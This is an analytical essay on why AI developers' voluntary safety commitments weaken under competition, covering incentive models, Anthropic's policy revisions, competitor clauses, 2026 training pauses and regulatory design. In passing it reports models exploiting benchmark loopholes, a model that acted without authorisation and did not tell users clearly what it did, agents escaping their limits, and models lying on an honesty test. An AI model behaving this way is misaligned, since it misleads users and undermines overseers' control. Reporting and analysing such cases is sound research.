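Doubling the reward from 1 to 2 triples the measured work and cuts the unmeasured work from 0.67 to 0. The unmeasured work is as useful as before, but the engineers drop it because measured work now brings a larger reward. An outsider who sees only the measured work might conclude that the developer has become three times as careful.

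The developer gives up one unit of unmeasured work for every two units of measured work it adds. A higher reward therefore makes the public less safe if unmeasured work prevents more than twice as much harm per unit as measured work. That seems unlikely for ordinary product faults, which a good set of tests will mostly catch, but more plausible for dangers nobody has seen before.

One remedy is to reward the unmeasured work more. At $b = 2$, raising its reward from 1 to 1.5 brings $u$ back to 0.67, but somebody has to observe the work well enough to reward it. Holmström and Milgrom also considered keeping the incentives for measured tasks weak, or giving the two kinds of task to different people. If separate teams did the work and did not compete for resources, the last cost term would disappear and $u$ would stay at 1 for any $b$.

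Measured work can also make unmeasured work easier. Logs that a developer keeps for a required report may help its engineers investigate strange behaviour that no test covers. If the last cost term is $-mu/2$ instead of $+mu/2$, raising $b$ from 1 to 2 increases unmeasured work from 2 to 2.67. The model therefore implies that a check should use as little as possible of what other safety work needs, not that checks are harmful in general.

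### When it pays to do only what is checked

Now suppose that a developer either does all the unmeasured work or skips it. Let $c$ be the cost of the work, $q$ the chance that outsiders discover the developer skipped it, and $F$ the penalty if they do, including lawsuits and lost customers. A safety-first developer pays $c$ for certain, while a compliance-only developer expects to lose $qF$. Both do the checked work, so its cost cancels out. Compliance-only is more profitable when

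$$c > qF, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{c}{F}.$$

With a cost of 3 and a penalty of 20, safety-first has the higher payoff only if the chance of exposure is above 15%. Several factors can change this threshold.

| Situation | Cost | Penalty | Exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| The developer's leaders value the work itself at 1 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| A close rival makes delay more expensive | 5 | 20 | 25% |
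| Exposure comes three years later, and the developer discounts at 30% a year | 3 | 9.1 | 33% |
| Outsiders excuse a developer that passed its audit | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| The developer had publicly promised to do the work | 3 | 30 | 10% |

A chance of exposure above 15% may be hard to achieve. Outsiders usually learn about skipped work only if it leads to an accident and somebody traces the cause. With a 30% chance of an accident and a 40% chance that investigators then trace it to the skipped work, the chance of exposure is 12%.

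In the last row of the table, developers have a reason to keep their promises and also a reason to make them vague. A company that says it will "consider" delaying a dangerous model gets some of the credit it would get for promising to delay, and nobody can later prove that it didn't consider a delay.

The penalty may also depend on what other developers do. If all of them skip the same work, a company caught skipping it can say that it followed industry practice, and courts often treat custom as evidence of reasonable care. Suppose the penalty is 10 when no rival does the unmeasured work and rises steadily to 30 when all of them do. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected penalty for skipping the work is 2 in the first case and 6 in the second, while doing the work costs 3. An industry where everyone does the work and one where everyone skips it are then both stable, and the tipping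 share is 25%. But developers can't easily see whether their rivals do unmeasured work, so an industry could be above the tipping share without any of its members knowing.

### What staff inside technology companies report

Two interview studies found that having principles, a team and a review process did not reliably change products. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, between February and July 2023.

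Adoption stopped at compliance mainly because ethics staff had little authority. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they had launch dates to meet. According to Ali and colleagues, product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when there was little time to change it. One director said he had never needed the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A scientist in Ahlawat and colleagues' study worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but had only three months to work on a major product before launch and was told that the findings would make no difference.

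Ethics staff had much more influence over measuring problems than over fixing them. One team got a fairness metric built into its company's platform for testing new features, but found it harder to get engineers to act on the metric. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's goals, whereas fixing it can delay a launch or remove a feature. When an ethics team wanted to restrict what users could do with a generative AI product, the product team kept the disputed function and accepted more caution elsewhere.

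Companies' own targets added to the difficulty. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that slowing its platform would lose less money than leaving it alone, and never saw evidence that strong. Some engineers given fairness tools asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, though there was often no legal standard. Others worried that fairer models would be less accurate.

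These accounts also reveal a problem with Holmström and Milgrom's idea of separating the tasks. A separate ethics team has time for work that product teams would neglect, but it depends on those teams to act on what it finds. Many of the people interviewed relied on personal relationships to get product teams to act, but frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships and gave the intern three bosses in three months.

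Ahlawat and colleagues also provide some direct evidence for the multitask problem. Legal risk was the most effective argument for persuading product teams to act, and one participant thought a single lawyer citing a regulation could overrule any number of unhappy executives. But a few participants complained that legal compliance had taken over much of their teams' goals, leaving too few resources for work such as explaining AI decisions to users. The paper's title refers to the ethics work that remains: work that regulators require, that improves the product or that ends a public relations crisis.

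A few complaints can't show how often compliance displaces other work, or whether the public was worse off when it did. People who work on ethics may also see more need for ethics work than a neutral observer would. Both sets of interviews predate the first frontier safety framework and mostly concern issues such as bias and toxic content. Safety teams at frontier developers may have more power over releases. But they also face launch dates and rivals, and the harms they worry about are even harder to prove in advance.

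### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities, and to protect against theft of their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

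*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September.

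Companies did best on promises that demanded little of them or helped them sell. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only Google and Inflection provided enough evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, but its scores for individual companies match only the lower figure.) The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because half the companies did not make models that generate audio or images and mostly received credit anyway.

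This pattern is consistent with decoupling but does not prove it. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Scores can also be too generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The judgements were often difficult, and two researchers who scored every item separately initially agreed on 76%, compared with about half expected from guessing.

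The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed the companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what the same companies would have done without it, and they have not published that.

### What safety ratings measure

Ratings of AI developers can disagree because they score different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only companies' written commitments. A developer could therefore raise its score by publishing better promises without changing its practices, and a developer with excellent but unpublished practices would score badly.

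A framework's text can still show whether outsiders could tell if a developer broke its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. Most also score near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, the kind of work the multitask model predicts firms will neglect. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies as internal tools than to outsiders who want to hold them to account.

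For the Future of Life Institute's broader summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which include the results of four sets of model tests as well as published policies, news reports and a company survey. On a scale that goes up to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, they had scored 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. The leaders made no measurable progress in about half a year, and the slight declines are meaningless because the index had new indicators and a new panel member. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risks.

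The index also describes specific cases of decoupling. Meta has a reasonable written policy on whistleblowing, but the institute says the company undermines it by actively enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta. xAI has set risk thresholds but has no procedure for deciding about release when one is crossed. These cases are more informative than the overall grades because they let readers compare a company's rule with what it did or failed to set up.

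The institute acknowledges that it must assume company reports are truthful and that it struggles to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Its grades for safety frameworks also use indicators from SaferAI, the non-profit behind Stelling and colleagues' scores, so agreement between the two ratings is not independent confirmation.

Testing the models avoids relying on what companies write about themselves. In December 2026, the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task in 0.8% of cases. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%, more often than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, even though xAI had failed the Future of Life Institute's index and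 Google DeepMind had come third. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it had to process. A single grade for a company can therefore be a poor guide to how each of its models behaves.

Tests of behaviour have a weakness too, because developers are measured on published benchmarks and can train their models to do well on them. The tests also can't show how a company would act if a promising model failed them.

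### Can a hollow policy become a real one?

Defenders of voluntary policies can reply that a policy adopted for show may still come to affect what the company does. A company that wants to look responsible has to hire people to run its programme, and many of them will believe in it. They can cite the policy in arguments with their managers, and journalists and campaigners can judge the company against it. In the compliance-only condition, publishing a policy can therefore raise both the chance of exposure and the penalty for skipping the work.

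Ahlawat and colleagues found some evidence for this. Some of the ethics staff they interviewed had introduced reviews before product releases. The reviews were optional at first, and staff had to ask teams to take part. Leadership later supported the reviews, and they became compulsory. The slow start gave ethics staff time to learn what worked and product teams time to get used to the reviews. At companies with mature procedures, senior leaders sometimes read the paperwork closely enough to notice cherry-picked data, and product teams had to make essential changes before release. A crisis could also have lasting effects, as when one engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content during high-risk periods grew into a broader project.

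This evidence comes from people describing their own successes, so it may be too favourable. The scientist whose findings would make no difference also worked at a company with well-developed procedures. A compulsory review forces a product team to listen, but it changes the outcome only if the reviewers can delay the product or persuade someone who can.

The history of corporate privacy work supports both sides. Privacy officers introduced internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. But the legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that companies kept these professionals out of important product decisions, and that courts and regulators came to accept paperwork as evidence of compliance. Lauren Edelman had described the same process in employment discrimination law, where companies' interpretations of the law gradually shaped what it required. If having a policy protects a company in court,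 the penalty for ignoring the policy's purpose falls, and a hollow policy can last indefinitely.

Outside pressure can make a company act on its promises. According to *AI #197*, from thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of the embedded evaluators that Altman had promised. Breaking the promise would have been embarrassing because it was easy to check and a direct rival had made the same one. How much the evaluators will see is less clear, and a company could admit them but keep them away from its hardest decisions.

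Employees usually know first when a company is ignoring its own policy, but speaking up can end their careers. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, and had no protection. Several participants thought colleagues from marginalised groups faced greater pressure. The people most likely to put a policy into practice may therefore be the first to leave, which would make the company's later conduct less likely to be exposed.

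## What have developers done when safety commitments became costly?

If nobody else can enforce a safety promise, a company that finds it too burdensome can rewrite it rather than break or quietly ignore it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example, since the company publishes each version with a log of changes.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped its capability thresholds and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central condition: if scaling outpaced Anthropic's safety procedures, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe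 that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

The next three versions each relaxed at least one requirement, although two of them also added new capability thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) records other changes. Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because frequent rounds had left staff too little time to improve their methods. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security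 standard, which no longer required measures to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and in this case the policy seems to have had some effect. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections even though it had not yet established whether the model crossed the threshold for them.

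Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause, though part of it remains in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

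| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
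| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has not committed to any delay if a rival is close behind and at least one competitor is careless. This case matters most in the models of racing, but it is missing from the table. Amodei has said that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that the first commitment requires. The second commitment does not apply if even one competitor is careless.

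A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Models may be close to meeting this definition. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI. However, Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with the pace expected without significant help from AI, so METR's estimate doesn't show whether the company has crossed it.

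Later revisions kept this structure. In April 2026 Anthropic revised the policy to state more clearly that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has the appendix.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

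Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring a model dangerous could trigger a ruinous slowdown, and he felt this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that it wasn't dangerous. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, a promise that attaches severe consequences to finding a model dangerous can bias the test, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

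Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers, at first opposed the change but were later mostly persuaded. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause when required, which would put it behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks going ahead is justified, including for some models it uses only internally.

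Williams and Freund still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause attracts far more attention than publishing a report that admits the risk is high. Anthropic also now starts from weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start from strong ones and lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones.

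Critics see Anthropic's abandonment of earlier safety commitments as a broken promise. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that people relied on those commitments, and that abandoning them makes later coordination harder, both between developers and with governments. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to company safety policies, describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* how Anthropic wrote a separate and much less detailed document to comply with California's SB 53. The detailed policy is therefore voluntary, and the legally binding one attaches no firm safeguards to its risk tiers.

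The critics' point about trust seems stronger the more people believed the old promise. Restraint in a stag hunt depends on trust, and rivals have now read that Anthropic will not bind itself to wait while any of them is careless. Rivals who never believed the promise have lost nothing and gained a more credible offer from Anthropic to be careful if all of them are. Since October 2024 the exception had covered almost any careless rival, so a close reader had good reason to doubt the promise. Many people apparently did not read it that closely, and Anthropic did little to correct them.

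The new policy relies on public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but does not treat as binding. One was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. A non-binding goal can therefore produce real work, but Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it, and meeting it did not require delaying a model.

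### Clauses that tie safeguards to a rival's

Anthropic's 2024 exception is a *competitor clause*, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards or its commitment to wait because of what rivals do. Williams and colleagues found some version of this in at least six frameworks.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the top two grades in OpenAI's framework, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that sentence in September, but it can still lower the security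 around a model if public models with similar abilities have weaker security.

Meta measures a model's risk partly by comparing it with other models. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so an equally dangerous rival model could keep Meta's below the threshold. Microsoft and Amazon measure how much a model adds beyond tools that are already available, which may include competitors' models.

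The justification rests on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The argument is that if a terrorist can already get help from one model, strict safeguards on a second cost its developer money and protect nobody. Williams and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle but doubt that its conditions hold. The terrorist would have to know about the weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents are different, because the number of people who receive dangerous medical advice grows with the number who use a careless chatbot. The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one did would be almost 2%.

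A developer would also have to know how capable and how well protected its rival's model is, and companies struggle to determine either for their own models. A mistake could also be expensive in court, because a company that adopted a safeguard and later removed it would have trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### How three firms can lower their safeguards step by step

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a year and block 90% of them, so that 300 succeed in total. C then weakens its safeguards to release sooner. A and B have clauses like OpenAI's and weaken theirs in response, but each stays slightly more protective than the firm it is responding to. C counts only the risk its model adds to what is already available. Because A's and B's models now let through nearly as many dangerous requests as its own, C concludes that weakening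 its safeguards again would add little risk.

| Step | Share the moving firm now blocks | Successful requests, all firms | Increase at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% (all three) | 300 | |
| C cuts | 85% | 350 | 17% |
| B follows | 86% | 390 | 11% |
| A follows | 87% | 420 | 8% |
| C cuts again | 80% | 470 | 12% |
| B follows | 81% | 520 | 11% |
| A follows | 82% | 570 | 10% |

Each of the six steps raises the total by at most 17%, but together they nearly double it. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than its rival's slows the decline but can't stop it if the rival weakens its safeguards again.

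The marginal-risk argument has some merit here. If attackers always found the weakest model and switched to it without difficulty, all 3,000 requests would go to C after its first cut, and 450 would succeed whatever A and B did. The cuts by A and B would do harm only by giving C a reason for its second cut, which would raise the total to 600.

A fixed baseline would stop the cuts early. A rule against any cut that takes the total more than 20% above the original 300 would allow C's first cut but block B's. However, someone would have to measure the total, and no developer can count the requests that succeed on a rival's model.

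It is unclear whether any developer has used such a clause. Under version 3.1, Anthropic can still argue from marginal risk, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. This makes Anthropic less likely to reduce safeguards quietly, though both bodies are part of the company.

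### Did developers shorten or skip testing?

Developers rarely publish how long they tested a model, so the most specific claims about testing time come from unnamed people. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. In its public evaluation of o3, one of those newer models, METR wrote that it had worked in a relatively short time, which supports part of the newspaper's report, but neither source shows what longer testing would have found.

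Company documents are better evidence of skipped or disputed safety steps than of shortened ones. Gallagher, a critic of the companies, describes three cases.

The clearest example is xAI. In August 2025 it wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just within the limit.

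In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Critics read its framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and argued that the framework required the safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The company said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

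The evidence against Google is weaker. That same month, it released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material improvement, but a spokesperson first pointed to the older model's evaluations and later mentioned additional tests Google had run. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on that model. If so, users had a new frontier model for a week before its evaluation appeared, though Google may well have done the tests in time.

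Only xAI had published a number that outsiders could check, so only xAI's breach is hard to dispute.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the second half of 2026 several developers held back models or training runs.

| What the developer did | Trigger | Length | Stated cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused one kind of training (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | None given | Over |
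| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | Further security incidents | Unclear | A serious competitive cost, with no figure | Unclear whether it continued |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Results of internal tests | No date set | None given | Outsiders were testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Meta delayed a Muse model (announced in September) | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
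| Anthropic postponed training its next model and paused general release of new frontier models (November) | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks for training | "Costly delays" | In force, with a review due in January |

Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. Too little is known about the delay for it to be strong evidence either way.

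OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but delayed it. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), a Chinese review of that week's AI news, reports that the model had improved greatly at complex reasoning, but that it acted without authorisation and didn't tell users clearly enough what it had done. OpenAI launched other products instead. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, came close to Astra at coding and computer use for a fifth of the price, which presumably reduced the commercial harm of the delay. Some bank analysts thought the delay made commercial sense, because an agent that exceeded its authority could expose OpenAI to claims from large customers.

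The September pause was probably harder on the company. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, describes a 30 November statement in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the pause had put the company at a serious competitive disadvantage. Rivals did not stop in the meantime. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its most capable ones.

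OpenAI also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because of concern about AI safety. In *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, Curry (2026) thought this might give Anthropic more room for its own listing. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion. OpenAI's delay left the public market to a rival, though postponing a listing doesn't make a model safer. OpenAI could still raise money privately, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

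Eleven days after listing, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were following, including senior leaders from the teams that build the models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* adds that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. The company also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop stronger ones. Amodei wants a law that would extend this wait to 60 to 90 days.

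Six weeks is a lot to give up when competitors are a few months apart, as Amodei argued, but it is a small slowdown over a year. A developer that advances at twice the previous year's pace but pauses for six weeks still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research during the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The transfer of staff may improve safety more than the extra weeks, particularly if it lasts.

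The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. This is encouraging if developers cut corners because they fear losing capital, but one day's share price can't show why the shares rose. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, the shares had fallen a long way since their first day of trading, and investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful.

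### Promises, incidents and scrutiny

OpenAI's training pauses followed security incidents, at least one of which had already become a public scandal. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra rested on its own tests but came while the incidents were still in the news. Altman and Brockman presented the September pause as proof of their commitment to safety, but a developer that had to explain to customers and governments how its agents had escaped their limits would have had strong reasons to pause even without that commitment.

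Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for restraint without an incident. Amodei described it as proactive, and nothing in the appendix on competitors appears to have required it. He had already called for pacing in September, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which the company planned a policy framework on the speed of development. The delay also followed intense criticism. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, that a coalition had declared it not to be a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed. Only weeks before the delay, METR had found that Anthropic's development had sped up.

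Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, then delayed a model that no rule obliged it to delay. This supports its claim that it didn't need the old wording to act carefully. But for its rivals, a voluntary delay is a poor substitute for a promise, because they can't predict when Anthropic will wait or for how long. Within hours, OpenAI published its own statement, in which Altman and Brockman called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. According to Webtekno, they proposed no way to enforce the limits they described.

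OpenAI is the closest example of a developer holding back while a rival gained, because Anthropic released models and raised a record sum during those months. But OpenAI kept selling its existing models and launched new ones, and nobody has measured how many customers it lost. Anthropic's delay had lasted only a few weeks by December. Amodei has said he will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. If a competitor released a clearly stronger model before then and Anthropic still waited, that would be much better evidence of a safety-first norm than the original announcement.

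## When does regulation keep developers safe, and when does it backfire?

A regulator can penalise a developer for taking a safety shortcut, while a court can usually penalise it only after somebody has been hurt and can prove it. In the two-firm example, a rule backed by a fine raises $k$, the penalty for speed, for both firms. If the fine a firm expects to pay is large enough, Safe becomes its better choice whatever its rival does. Neither firm has to trust the other or go first, and neither falls behind by being careful, because its rival has the same reason to be careful.

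But the rule has to cover both firms. Suppose $k$ is 0.5 without the rule, and the rule covers only one firm. The covered firm plays Safe, loses its customers to its rival, and earns 0, while the rival plays Fast and earns 4.5. Without the rule, both would have played Fast and earned 1.5 each.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

The two firms in that example compete for the same customers, but many AI products pass from one firm to another. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for customers such as hospitals or law firms. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of these two firms a safety standard should cover.

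In the model, the regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The developer then chooses how safe and capable to make its AI model. The specialist can add safety and capability but can't reduce either, and the two firms share the revenue from the finished product.

In the paper's main example, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the two firms split equally. Adding an amount $z$ of safety costs a firm $z^2$. Each firm therefore adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.5.

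Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does less. Without the rule, if the developer did no safety work, the specialist would still add only 0.25, leaving the product at 0.25. Under the rule, the specialist would have to raise it to 0.4. The developer then earns $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ by doing no safety work, compared with $0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.25^2 = 0.1875$ by continuing as before. So it stops its safety work, the specialist does the legal minimum, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

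The table applies the same formulas to other standards. It leaves out what the firms earn from capability, which is another 0.19 each.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Developer 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
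| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a standard for the specialist alone backfires if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower standard changes nothing, while a higher one makes the product safer, but the specialist pays for all of the improvement and will leave the market if the standard is too strict. A standard for the developer alone never backfires in this model, because the developer moves first and no earlier participant can respond by doing less.

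In the last row, final safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. A voluntary agreement to do the same would not have held, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25, and the developer would have expected that. The standard makes both firms' promises believable. Laufer and colleagues point out that the firms would be willing to pay for such a rule.

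Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as here, and both firms would invest in safety and capability without regulation, then at least one weak standard for the specialist backfires. The same effect appeared in simulations where the firms bargained over how to split the revenue.

### Why Tsoy's model gives a different answer

By contrast, minimum standards never reduce safety in Tsoy's model of a provider and its competing customers. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and leave out competition and bargaining between the firms.

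The two models probably reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about the costs and benefits of safety work. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives from the developer. Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed level of safety, because each further unit of safety training costs the same but prevents fewer accidents. If the provider does less, the firms make up the difference even without a rule, so a weak standard gives the provider no new opportunity to leave work to them. Bargaining alone can't explain the different results, because Laufer and colleagues found that regulation can backfire with bargaining too, although the two models treat bargaining differently.

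Which model fits depends on the specialist. A bank that sets a maximum error rate for its chatbot will keep working until errors fall to that rate, as in Tsoy's model. A start-up that can spare one engineer for safety will do what that engineer has time for, which is closer to Laufer and colleagues' model. Nobody appears to have measured which kind of specialist is more common.

A regulator that doesn't know whether a rule will backfire can avoid the danger by regulating the developer first. The European Union has done this, though partly by accident. It began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, but amendments had postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which will cover many specialists, to December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Once both sets of rules apply, the standard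 for developers will still have to be demanding enough, because in Laufer and colleagues' model, a strict-looking rule for specialists can also backfire when combined with a lax one for developers.

### What gives a regulator a reason to enforce

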